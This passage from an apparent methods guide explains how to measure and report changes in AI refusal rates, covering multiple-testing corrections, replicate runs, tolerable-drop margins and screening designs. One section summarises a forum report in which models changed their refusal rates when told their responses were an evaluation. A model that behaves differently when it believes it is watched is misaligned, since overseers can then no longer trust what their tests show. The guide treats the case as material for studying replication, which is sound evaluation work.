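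However, this calculation counts every p-value below 0.05 equally, and the reading's p-value is much lower, at 0.0075. The Bonferroni correction multiplies a p-value by the number of tests, here 6, which gives 0.045. That is still below 0.05, so the number of tests alone is not a reason to dismiss the reading.

Two other common corrections, Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, also give an adjusted p-value of 0.045, assuming the two readings from the first run, which have no published intervals, have standard errors similar to the rest. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and no adjusted value can be lower than the one before it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

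The corrected value is close enough to 0.05 that reasonable choices can push it higher than that. For the invented pattern, the sign-flip test gives 0.057 after correction. If the tester also counts the six readings from the general-knowledge quiz, the t-test gives 0.09. With the largest of the clustered standard errors in the audit's text, the corrected p-value for six tests is about 0.3. Xu and colleagues say they report roughly a dozen p-values over the whole study and correct within groups of related tests but not across them. A tester should decide before the run which comparisons belong together, because afterwards it is easy to find a grouping that gives the preferred answer.

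The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas illustrates this with published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two. He had only the overall scores, so he could not compare the models' answers question by question. A paired test, which does this, might have separated more of the models.

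Testing each of nine categories at three later checkpoints requires 27 tests. If the tests were independent, an unchanged model would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 75% of the time. An exact sign-flip test produces fewer false positives here, but only because each category has so little data. With five prompts in a category, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so even a change from complete refusal to complete compliance would not be significant at the 0.05 level.

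Testing single prompts is even harder. If a model refuses a prompt in all four samples at checkpoint 0 and in none of four at the later checkpoint, Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of counts, gives a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. That is far from significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 prompts. Even a complete reversal on one prompt would need seven samples at each checkpoint to be significant.

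Correction worked well in the audit's mathematics results, where there were enough samples. Xu and colleagues compared repeated evaluations of the untrained model on 60 competition problems, using 128 samples per problem in each evaluation and running 660 tests. Without correction, 13 tests were significant at the 5% level, although the model was the same throughout. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, none was. The uncorrected count is lower than the 33 expected at a 5% error rate, probably because exact tests on small counts tend to be conservative.

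### Significant results exaggerate the change

A small probe also exaggerates the changes it detects. With a standard error of 4 points, a reading has to be at least 7.8 points from zero to be significant. If the true drop is 2 points, any significant reading is at least about four times the true size. Only about 8% of readings would be significant, and about 9% of those would have the wrong sign, showing an increase in refusals. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described these in 2014 as errors of magnitude and errors of sign.

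| True drop | Chance of a significant reading | Average size of a significant reading | Significant readings with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% | 9.6 points | 9% |
| 5 points | 24% | 10.2 points | 0.3% |
| 10 points | 71% | 12.0 points | almost none |

The average significant reading is between about 10 and 12 points in every row, although the true drop varies by a factor of five. A significant reading of 11.5 points is therefore typical for this probe at any of these true drops. Larger true drops produce significant readings more often, so the reading is still some evidence for a larger change, but its size is not a reliable estimate of the true drop.

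With ten prompts, significant results overstate the true change more. Whatever the true change, a measured fall can be significant on the sign-flip test only if it is at least 15 points with four samples per prompt, or at least 60 points with one.

A tester can correct for exaggeration by combining the reading with a prior judgement of how large such changes usually are. If the tester expected the true change to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the distributions are normal, the best estimate after a reading of −11.5 points is that reading multiplied by 3² / (3² + 4.1²), or about −4 points, where 4.1 is the reading's standard error. If the tester had considered much larger changes plausible, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate would be about −9.8 points. The prior judgement would matter much less with a more precise probe. With a standard error of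 1 point, the two estimates would be −10.4 and −11.4 points.

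## Running the probe again and reading the replicates

A significant drop on a small probe may be real, exaggerated or due to chance, and further analysis of the same responses can't determine which. Running the probe again on the same stored checkpoints gives a tester more evidence. Xu and colleagues ran their 50-prompt refusal probe and their 200-question general-knowledge quiz three times each for every training method.

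| Run | Refusal change, majority vote | 95% interval | Quiz change, majority vote | Quiz change, STaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 points | none available | +10.6 points | +6.3 points |
| 2 | −11.5 points | −19.6 to −3.4 | +2.0 points | +7.0 points |
| 3 | −0.5 points | −8.0 to +7.0 | +1.5 points | +2.0 points |

Every run used the same checkpoints, prompts, number of samples and scoring rule. The model generated new responses at every checkpoint, including checkpoint 0, so both refusal rates used to calculate each change were measured again. Under majority-vote self-training, the later checkpoint gave 3 fewer refusals out of 200 than checkpoint 0 in run 1, 23 fewer in run 2 and 1 fewer in run 3. Since the checkpoints were the same each time, the differences between runs are measurement error.

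Run 1 has no interval because the auditors logged only its totals. They call its refusal result "not significant", which is almost certainly right because the difference is only three responses.

### The quiz and its unstable starting score

The quiz, MMLU-Redux, is a corrected version of a widely used multiple-choice exam, and the model answered each question once at temperature 0. After run 1 alone, the auditors could have reported that majority-vote training on mathematics had raised general knowledge by 10.6 points. In runs 2 and 3, the gain was only 2.0 and 1.5 points (p = 0.58 and 0.72). The auditors point out that 10.6 points is the largest of six readings whose median is about 4.

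Part of the problem is that the starting score varied. The untrained model scored between 58.1% and 61.0% in the STaR runs, but between 55.0% and 64.5% in the majority-vote runs. The wider range is a net difference of 19 questions out of 200. If a changed answer is equally likely to become right or wrong, a difference that large would be surprising unless about 90 answers had changed between runs. In the auditors' mathematics test at temperature 0, only 16 of 200 verdicts changed. Random changes in single answers therefore seem too rare to explain the range, and something that affects a whole run may have differed.

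One possibility is that run 1 was scored differently. With 200 questions, scores move in steps of half a point, so a gain can be 6.5 or 10.5 points but not 6.3 or 10.6. The gains in run 1 therefore can't come from 200 scored questions at both checkpoints. The auditors may have left out responses with no readable answer in that run. If so, run 1 of the quiz isn't strictly a replicate of the other two.

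The auditors say that STaR's quiz gain replicates because it is positive in all three runs and a paired test gives p = 0.029 in run 2. In run 3, however, the p-value is 0.60. They say that the refusal drop under majority-vote self-training does not replicate, although refusals also fall in all three runs, with a significant drop in run 2 and a drop close to zero in run 3. The number of significant runs gives no reason to treat the two results differently, but the effect sizes give some, since two of the three quiz gains are above 6 points and two of the three refusal drops are below 2.

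### Why counting significant runs misleads

The auditors set aside the 11.5-point drop because neither of the other runs reproduced it. This kind of comparison is flawed because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when chance alone could explain the difference between them. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this problem in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

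Gelman's *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example in which two identical experiments produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would ignore the first result and treat the second as very strong evidence. But the estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, and the standard error of a difference between two independent estimates is √2 times that of one estimate. The difference is therefore (2.81 − 1.28)/√2, or 1.1, times its standard error, which is ordinary for two runs of the same experiment.

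Counting significant runs is especially unreliable when a probe has low power. If the true drop is five points, a single run with 50 prompts has about a 24% chance of a significant result. If a tester runs the probe three times, with new prompts each time so that the results are independent, all three runs will be significant about 1% of the time. No more than one will be significant in 85% of cases, so a tester who requires two significant runs out of three will usually miss the drop. Even for a true drop of ten points, where each run has 71% power, all three runs will be significant only 36% of the time.

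Counting significant readings can also produce false alarms. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of at least one significant reading in three independent runs is 14%, and a tester who repeats a probe until it shows a drop will eventually find one.

The two runs in the audit that showed little change still help estimate the size of the drop. Their average is −1.0 points. If sampling noise were the only source of error, a true drop of 11.5 points on these 50 prompts would almost never produce two readings so close to zero, but a true drop of three points easily could.

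### Pooling the runs

Averaging the runs is a better approach. The mean of the three majority-vote readings is −4.5 points, or 27 fewer refusals out of 600.

To calculate an interval, a tester would normally combine the 12 samples of each prompt at each checkpoint and then test the 50 differences as before. The missing records from run 1 make this impossible here. An approximate interval can use the illustrative values from the section on sizing, where T, the variance of true changes between prompts, is 0.046, and W, the average sampling variance within a prompt, is 0.068. With three runs of four samples each, the variance of the mean is

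(0.046 + 2 × 0.068/12) / 50 = 0.00115.

The standard error is 3.4 points, and the 95% interval is about −11 to +2 points. Both figures assume that run 1 was as noisy as the others and that the runs differ only because of sampling noise. The interval depends heavily on these assumptions and on the question being asked.

| Question about the trained model | Assumption about the runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
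|---|---|---|---|
| Did refusals change on these 50 prompts? | They differ only by sampling noise | 1.5 points | −7 to −2 |
| Did refusals change on similar requests in general? | They differ only by sampling noise | 3.4 points | −11 to +2 |
| Did refusals change on these 50 prompts? | Their actual spread shows the noise | 3.5 points | −20 to +11 |

The last row doesn't use T or W. The three readings have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so the standard error is 6.1/√3. With only three readings, the multiplier from the t-distribution is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the interval is very wide.

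If the runs differed only by sampling noise, the pooled result would still be evidence of a small real drop on these prompts, even though the two quiet runs reduced the estimate from 11.5 points to 4.5.

Choosing which runs to include after seeing the results can also move the estimate by five points. Runs 2 and 3, the two with complete records, average −6.0 points. If the tester discards run 2 as an outlier, the remaining runs average −1.0. A tester should fix the number of runs in advance and include all of them unless a documented fault, such as a wrong setting, rules one out.

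### Runs that disagree too much

Gelman and Stern's warning usually leads to the conclusion that two results don't really differ, but runs 2 and 3 of the audit are 11 points apart, more than sampling noise readily explains. The table compares this gap with three estimates of the noise. Its last column gives the probability that all three runs would scatter at least this much by chance.

| Estimate of the noise | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | p-value for all three runs |
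|---|---|---|---|
| The published intervals, as if each run had its own prompts | 5.6 points | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Sampling noise if every prompt had the same refusal probability | 4.7 points | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| Sampling noise with the illustrative W | 3.7 points | 3.0 | 0.004 |

The estimate in the top row is too large because the published intervals include differences between prompts, which cancel when two runs use the same prompts. The middle row gives the most noise that independent samples could produce at an overall refusal rate of 0.87, because the noise is always lower when some prompts are refused more often than others. The auditors' prompts do differ in this way, so the bottom row is probably the closest estimate.

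The p-values come from the squared distances of the three readings from their mean, which sum to 3² + 7² + 4² = 74. Dividing this sum by the noise variance of a single reading gives a statistic Q, and for three runs the p-value is e^(−Q/2). With the illustrative W, the variance is 6.8, so Q is 10.9. These p-values are somewhat too small because the odd reading prompted the test. The same calculation for the three STaR readings gives p = 0.41, so those runs scatter about as much as expected from sampling noise.

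Several explanations are possible, and the published figures don't show which is right.

Chance remains one of them. The auditors measured many things, and a gap with a probability of a few per cent will sometimes appear.

Another possible explanation is that conditions on the server made the responses within one run resemble one another. The auditors looked for this effect in their mathematics results. They had eleven evaluations of the untrained model on 60 competition problems, with 128 samples per problem each time, and compared the scatter between evaluations with the scatter expected from independent samples. The ratio was 0.966, where 1 means no extra scatter. This is good evidence that the mathematics evaluations were interchangeable, but the auditors did not report the same check for the refusal probe. Ordinary batching is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Kadadekar found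 that it rarely flips a refusal.

The set-up may also have differed between runs without the auditors noticing. They changed their logging between runs 1 and 2, so at least part of their code was different. But they kept the same kind of records in runs 2 and 3, the two runs whose results differ most.

The auditors report only the change in refusal rate between checkpoint 0 and the end, but the raw rates would help show which of the two readings was responsible for the 11.5-point drop. Both training methods started from the same untrained model, so three runs of each method give six readings of that model on the same prompts. If the checkpoint 0 reading from the run with the 11.5-point drop is much higher than the other five, it accounts for most of the drop. If it is similar to the others, the unusual reading is the one at the end.

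### What each kind of repetition reveals

All three runs tested one trained model on one set of prompts. Other kinds of repetition answer other questions.

| What the tester repeats | What stays fixed | What the differences reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Prompts and checkpoints | Noise from sampling and from the server |
| The whole comparison, on a frozen model | Prompts and model | How often the probe reports a false change |
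| The choice of prompts | Checkpoints | Dependence on the particular requests |
| Training, with a new random seed | Method and training data | Variation between training runs |

For a frozen-model test, the tester measures checkpoint 0 repeatedly and analyses the later readings as if they came from trained checkpoints. The test has to follow the same design as the real study. When the auditors compared two evaluations of the untrained model on their 1,163 mathematics problems, 4 problems appeared to have been learned and 5 lost. When they grouped the evaluations into sequences of four, to match the four checkpoints of a training run, the typical counts rose to 10 and 8. A tester who plans to report the lowest of three later refusal rates must also take the lowest of three later readings from the frozen model.

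A study with several training methods already has some repeated runs of the refusal probe, because every method starts from the same untrained model. The six readings of checkpoint 0 form three independent pairs, and any difference in refusal rate within a pair is measurement error.

Running the same prompts again cannot show whether a result depends on those prompts. The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes an experiment in which models had to rewrite harmful queries as harmless ones. The author ran the same 100 items three times on several models and reported only the average number of refusals. Adding the phrase increased refusals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three runs reduce sampling noise, but they still cover only one set of 100 items, and the averages don't show how much the runs differed.

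### A 22-point effect on a new set of prompts

A 2026 forum report, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, shows the value of testing a separate set of prompts. In the first experiment, which collected 16,000 responses from eight models, the author added a line to the system prompt saying that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response. With this line, the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests rose by 22 percentage points for the open model Qwen3-235B and fell by 34 points for Claude Opus 4.7.

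The author at first attributed the 22-point effect to Qwen3 noticing the evaluation and mentioning it in its written reasoning. To test this, the author pre-registered a second analysis, writing down the plan before seeing the data, and used prompts that did not overlap with the first set. The finding did not replicate. Mentioning an evaluation did not reliably predict more refusals.

The direction of the effect held up better than the explanation for it. On two broader samples of prompts, the added line still made Qwen3 refuse more, by 5.7 and 5.4 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 refuse less, by 6.0 and 6.7 points. The larger sample had 297 prompts per condition, and its intervals exclude zero for both models.

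The shift for Qwen3 was only about a quarter as large as before. The author attributes this to the wider range of prompts in the newer samples, which are not limited to plainly harmful ones. The first estimate may also have been exaggerated, as striking first results often are. The figures can't separate these explanations because the type of prompt changed along with the sample. Rerunning the first experiment on its original prompts would not have separated them either, since it would have repeated whatever was special about those prompts.

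The report warrants some caution because it has not been peer reviewed, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against writing produced with the help of language models. But the author reported that an earlier claim had failed and published the plans and data, which makes this a useful documented case.

A smaller case comes from a test of whether a model can repair faulty code. The blog post *Repair is just solving in disguise* describes an early gain of 3.4 points that its author half believed. The gain was one problem out of 30, measured against a weak starting score from an undertrained checkpoint. Counting how many problems had changed exposed the error without another run.

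### Retraining with new seeds

Even if every run of the probe agreed, the results would apply to only one trained model. To see how much the training itself varies, the auditors trained two more models with each method, changing the random seed but not the data. They compared all the models on the same 175 mathematics problems.

| Training method | Problems lost per problem gained, three seeds | Change in accuracy, three seeds |
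|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0.70, 0.74, 0.45 | +5.6, +5.6, +6.9 points |
| Majority vote | 0.55, 1.53, 1.33 | +4.0, −2.8, −1.0 points |

With 128 samples of each problem, sampling noise in these accuracy changes is less than half a point, so the differences between the majority-vote models are much too large to be explained by it. One seed produced a model that was better at these problems, and the other two produced models that were worse.

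The auditors saw a more extreme case when they used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. On a harder set of problems, the model eventually repeated itself endlessly with all three seeds. At checkpoint 1, every response hit the length limit with one seed, but only 18% did with another. A refusal probe at that checkpoint would have tested a broken model with the first seed and a mostly working one with the second.

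The auditors did not report refusal readings for the extra seeds. To make a claim about a training method, a tester should calculate one refusal change per separately trained model and treat it as a single observation. With three trained models, the interval again uses the 4.30 multiplier, so only a large and consistent change would be detectable.

### How many runs are enough

The auditors examined how many repeated evaluations they needed for one mathematics statistic. They took problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts and counted how many it solved at least twice in another 128. A single comparison gave 0 out of 25, which suggested that such false gains did not occur. When they compared all eleven evaluations with one another, the rate was 5.8%.

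They then recalculated this rate from every possible subset of the eleven evaluations. Subsets of four gave estimates from 2.2% to 9.8%, and subsets of nine gave estimates from 4.3% to 6.6%. They concluded that four evaluations were too few and nine were adequate.

This check is somewhat too optimistic. A subset of nine contains most of the data in the full set of eleven, so the two estimates are bound to be close. Nine new evaluations could have given a result further from the full-set estimate.

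The number nine does not apply to a refusal probe, because the mathematics statistic depends on rare successes on fewer than 30 problems, whereas a refusal change is an average over all the prompts. But one frozen comparison can't establish a false-change rate for a refusal probe either. The number of runs a refusal probe needs depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Runs of 50 prompts, four samples each | Standard error for similar requests in general | Standard error for these 50 prompts | Range for the true standard deviation between runs |
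|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 2.6 points | none |
| 3 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 1.2 points | 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate |

The standard errors again use the illustrative values and assume that runs differ only by sampling noise. Under that assumption, repeating a run is the same as taking more samples of each prompt, so it mainly helps with claims about these 50 prompts. Three runs are far too few to measure how much runs vary. The three majority-vote readings have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, but the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 points.

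Estimating how often a probe gives false alarms takes many more runs. If a tester makes n independent comparisons of a frozen model and none gives a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For eleven comparisons, this limit is 24%, as the auditors report for their mathematics test. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 5% takes 59 comparisons without a false alarm. With two readings each, that is 118 readings of the frozen model, which would cost no more than about $10 at the auditors' prices.

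A tester with a fixed number of responses can make the estimate more precise and still check whether runs disagree. Three runs of the auditors' probe use 600 responses per checkpoint and have a standard error of 3.4 points for requests in general. If the same 600 responses covered 150 prompts in two runs, with two samples of each prompt per run, the standard error would fall to 2.3 points and the tester could still compare the runs. With these values, a gap of more than about six points between the two runs would be a reason to look for a fault in the set-up before interpreting the average.

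## Stating what the results support

After the last run, the tester has an estimate of the change in refusals and an interval around it. Reports often state only whether a drop was statistically significant. They leave out how large a drop is still consistent with the data, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

### Three possible claims

A refusal probe can support the claim that refusals fell, or the claim that they did not fall by more than a stated margin, which is the largest drop the tester is willing to tolerate. If it supports neither, the tester can only report that the result is inconclusive.

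| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fell | The whole interval lies below zero | "The refusal rate fell by 8 points (95% interval 4.5 to 11.5)." |
| Refusals did not fall by more than the margin | The whole interval lies above minus the margin | "Any fall in the refusal rate was smaller than 15 points, our margin (measured change −4.5 points, 95% interval −11 to +2)." |
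| The probe cannot tell | The interval includes both zero and minus the margin | "The data are compatible with no change and with a fall of more than 5 points, our margin (95% interval −11 to +2)." |

The claims in the top two rows can both be true. If the margin is 5 points and the interval runs from −4 to −1, refusals really fell, but by a tolerable amount.

Each sentence also has to make clear which requests it covers. For example, if the three majority-vote runs differ only by sampling noise, their pooled interval excludes zero for the 50 requests in the probe but not for similar requests in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, similarly separates accuracy on a fixed set of ability-test questions from accuracy on all similar questions. It notes that two models may differ significantly on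 the first but not the second.

### Why "no significant drop" is not evidence of safety

A probe can fail to find a significant drop in the refusal rate because the model is unharmed or because the probe is too small. With ten prompts sampled once each, the rate has to fall by at least 60 points to be significant under an exact test. If "no significant drop" counts as a pass, almost any training method would pass this probe, including one that halves the refusal rate. A developer could also improve the chance of passing by using fewer prompts.

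Xu and colleagues avoid this mistake by concluding only that any change in refusals is smaller than about eleven points. They do not claim that self-training causes a loss of refusals or that it causes none, and the bound allows for either no effect or one large enough to matter. Their ethics statement calls the result "a bound and not a clearance" and warns readers not to treat the study as evidence that a self-training method is safe to deploy without supervision.

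The caution is right, but the eleven-point figure has a weak basis. It is the probe's minimum detectable change, and a single run would miss a true drop of that size about one time in five. One of the majority-vote runs also showed a significant drop, with an interval reaching −19.6 points. The pooled interval of −11 to +2 points is a better basis for nearly the same bound, but it assumes the runs differ only by sampling noise, which is doubtful because their results vary so widely.

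The data support a tighter bound for STaR. Its three readings average −2.2 points and vary about as much as expected from sampling noise. If we use the illustrative sampling variance from earlier sections and assume the first run was as noisy as the others, the 95% interval for similar requests is about −8 to +3 points. A five-point drop is well within this range, but the ten-point drop from the original ten-prompt probe is outside it.

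### Testing against a tolerable drop

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the standard one. They only need to show that it isn't much worse, not that it works better, so they use a method called non-inferiority testing. Before the trial, they choose the largest loss of effectiveness they would tolerate. Afterwards, they check whether the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that limit.

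For the pooled majority-vote interval of −11 to +2 points, the result depends on the margin.

| Margin | Comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | −11 is above −15 | Refusals did not fall by more than 15 points |
| 5 points | −11 is below −5 | The probe cannot tell |

Failing the test at a margin of 5 points doesn't show that refusals fell by more than 5 points, because the interval also contains zero. If the tester uses the actual spread between the three runs, the interval for these 50 prompts is −20 to +11 points, so the test fails even at a margin of 15 points.

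With a 95% interval, a model whose true drop exactly equals the margin passes 2.5% of the time. This error rate is the same for any number of prompts, provided the interval is accurate. A smaller probe has a wider interval, so it is less likely to pass a harmless model. This gives the developer a reason to use more prompts.

The table shows how many prompts a tester needs for an 80% chance of passing. It uses the same illustrative variances as before, with four samples per prompt.

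| Margin | Prompts needed if the true change is zero | Prompts needed if the true drop is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | about 30 | about 40 |
| 10 points | about 60 | about 100 |
| 5 points | about 250 | about 700 |
| 2 points | about 1,600 | no number is enough |

A single run of the auditors' 50 prompts is therefore adequate for a 15-point margin but not for a 5-point margin, because a model with no average change would pass at 5 points only about 24% of the time.

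Someone has to choose the margin, meaning how much extra compliance with harmful requests is acceptable, because statistics can't determine it. The choice depends on the starting refusal rate and on how harmful the requests are. If a model refuses 87% of requests, a five-point drop raises compliance from 13% to 18%, an increase of about two-fifths. If it refuses 99%, the same drop raises compliance from 1% to 6%, which is six times as much. A developer might tolerate a five-point drop on mild, borderline requests but less than one point on requests for help with weapons.

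The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the result, because anyone who already knows that the interval ends at −11 can pick a margin of 12 and pass.

Every checkpoint should also be compared with checkpoint 0. Suppose each of four training rounds lowers the refusal rate by 4 points. With a large enough probe, every round passes a test that allows a drop of less than 5 points from the previous checkpoint, although the model has lost 16 points in total.

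### When a model refuses every prompt

A model that refuses all 50 prompts in a probe can still comply with some harmful requests. If it fails to refuse a fraction p of such requests, the chance of no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For small p, the solution is close to

p = 3/n,

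because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. For 50 prompts it gives 6%, and the exact figure is 5.8%.

| Independent prompts, all refused | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to mathematics problems that the untrained model never solved in 128 attempts. The true success rate on such a problem could still be as high as 2.3%, so they call these problems "base-unreached" instead of unsolvable.

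Repeated samples of one prompt don't count as separate prompts. If a model refuses all four samples of each of 50 prompts, 200 refusals give an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5%. That limit is valid for the average failure rate on those 50 requests, if the samples are independent. For harmful requests in general, the safe limit is still 3/50, or 6%, because the model might respond differently to requests the tester never tried. The rule also doesn't cover users who search for wording that gets past the refusal, since their requests are not a random sample.

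The rule also helps when a model refuses every prompt at both checkpoints. The usual paired interval then has zero width, but the later checkpoint could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%.

### Acting on a weak signal

A tester who sees a ten-point drop on a small probe has to decide whether to act on it. One argument for acting is that missing a real loss of safety can do much more harm than checking a false alarm. But if an alarm is published before anyone replicates it, other researchers may look for causes of an effect that doesn't exist, as could easily have happened with the ten-prompt result.

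A calculation shows that both arguments have merit. Suppose one trained model in ten is damaged, meaning its true refusal rate has dropped from 87% to 77%, and the other nine have not changed. Suppose also that responses are independent and every prompt has the same refusal probability. With ten prompts sampled once each, the probe shows a drop in 62% of the damaged models and 36% of the unchanged ones. A model that shows a drop therefore has a 16% chance of being damaged, up from 10% before the test.

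A 16% chance that a drop is real justifies a larger test if the harm from missing the damage would be more than about six times the expense of the test, which is almost certainly true for a model that many people will use. It doesn't justify publishing the drop as a finding, because about five in six such findings would be false.

Testers can build this into the design with an inexpensive screening run followed by a larger confirmatory run. Two proposals for AI safety testing have a similar structure, although neither is specifically about refusals. JRC, the European Commission's research service, recommends a tiered strategy that applies the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations selectively. An example safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets points during development that trigger lighter and full evaluations.

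The screen for a refusal probe could use the auditors' design of 50 prompts with four samples each and raise an alarm at any measured drop of more than 4 points. That threshold is only one standard error, far below the usual threshold for significance, so that the screen misses as few real drops as possible. After an alarm, the tester measures both checkpoints again on 250 new prompts and claims a drop only if this second result is significant.

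| True refusal change | Chance that the screen gives an alarm | Chance that the larger run finds a significant drop | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| −2 points | 31% | 20% | 6% |
| −5 points | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| −10 points | 93% | almost 100% | 93% |

False claims become rare, and 84% of models with no average change need no further testing. However, the design misses about half of all true five-point drops, mostly because the screen gives no alarm. Treating any measured drop as an alarm would raise the overall chance of detecting a five-point drop to 71%. Of the models with no average change, half would then need the larger probe, and 1.3% would be falsely reported as having dropped.

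The confirmatory prompts need to be new, so that the larger run doesn't repeat whatever was unusual about the first 50. The estimate in the final report should come from the confirmatory run alone, because even among models with no average change, those that trigger the alarm show an average drop of about 6 points on the screen. The tester should describe the screen separately.

If the confirmatory run finds no significant drop, the tester should compare the run's interval with the margin before calling the alarm false. With 250 prompts and a 5-point margin, a model with no average change passes this test about 80% of the time. A model that never triggered the alarm has not passed such a test, so the tester can't call it safe based on the screen alone.

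During the larger run, the developer can delay release or keep the earlier checkpoint, since both are easy to reverse. Adding refusal examples to the training data is harder to undo and could make the model refuse harmless requests, so the developer should wait until the larger run confirms the result before adding them.

Screening saves little if the larger run is cheap, and at the auditors' prices, one run of 250 prompts would cost less than $4. A laboratory that already has 300 good prompts might as well use them all every time and avoid the screen's misses. The two-stage design is more useful when each response is expensive to generate or a person has to grade it.

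### Reading a published refusal rate

Developers often publish refusal rates in a system card, the document released with a model, but the rates alone are rarely enough to judge a change. Suppose a card lists a refusal rate of 99% for the old model and 98% for the new one, both measured with one response to each of the same 1,000 prompts. The old model complied with 10 requests and the new one with 20. Whether this is a significant loss depends on which requests each model complied with.

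| Overlap between the two models' failures | Prompts that changed | p-value (exact McNemar test) |
|---|---|---|
| The new model complied with the same 10 and 10 more | 10 lost refusals, none gained | 0.002 |
| The new model complied with 20 different requests | 20 lost refusals, 10 gained | 0.10 |

The published rates would be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart a reader needs the results per prompt, or at least the standard error of the paired difference. If the card covers only the released model, it can't show whether refusals fell during training and later recovered.

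Miller wrote in 2024 that developers usually printed the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether it was significantly better. He named the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a notable exception because it included confidence intervals for a number of tests. Those intervals were probably too narrow for reading tests with several questions per passage, because the calculation did not account for questions being clustered by passage. He suggested printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, with the number of questions and clusters beside it. For a comparison of two models, he suggested adding the paired difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores.

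### What official guidance covers

Governments have begun to recommend similar practices. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide recommends using a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of test items, and running several trials per item to measure sampling variation. It also recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent), and checking automated graders against human judgements. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice.

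The guidance also advises evaluators to tune a test on one set of items and report its result on another, and refers them to a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute for details. A tester who adjusted a refusal probe's prompts or scoring rule after seeing some responses therefore needs new prompts for the final measurement.

However, the guidance is mainly for tests of ability, and it explicitly excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results. Refusal testers can use its methods, but it contains no official limit on how large a drop is tolerable.

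NIST is also preparing broader guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments until the end of March 2026 on draft voluntary practices, including some for analysing and reporting results. In its February publication on statistical models, NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use and disclose its assumptions.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that their results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. The chapter's examples of how a developer may show this include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power,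 and repeated runs under different conditions. These examples are not minimum standards, and the code sets no number of prompts or runs.

One part of the code resembles a non-inferiority test. A developer may treat a new model as similarly safe to an earlier one if, among other conditions, its scores on simple capability tests are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also include a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. The code does not give a figure for either margin, so the developer has to choose and justify both.

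### What a report should contain

A reader can judge a claimed refusal change if the report includes:

- the prompts, or a description of their topics and severity with a few examples, and the number that are really distinct;
- the number of samples per prompt, the temperature and the other running conditions at each checkpoint;
- the scoring rule and how often it agrees with human labels at the first and last checkpoints;
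- the refusal rate at every checkpoint the tester measured, including checkpoint 0;
- the paired refusal change with its interval, the method behind the interval, and whether it covers only these prompts or similar requests in general;
- the result of every run, including runs that showed nothing, and the number of separately trained models;
- the minimum detectable change, the tolerable drop, and the date on which the tester fixed each of them;
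- the number of comparisons the tester made, and any screening result that led to the final test;
- the individual responses, or a way for other researchers to request them.
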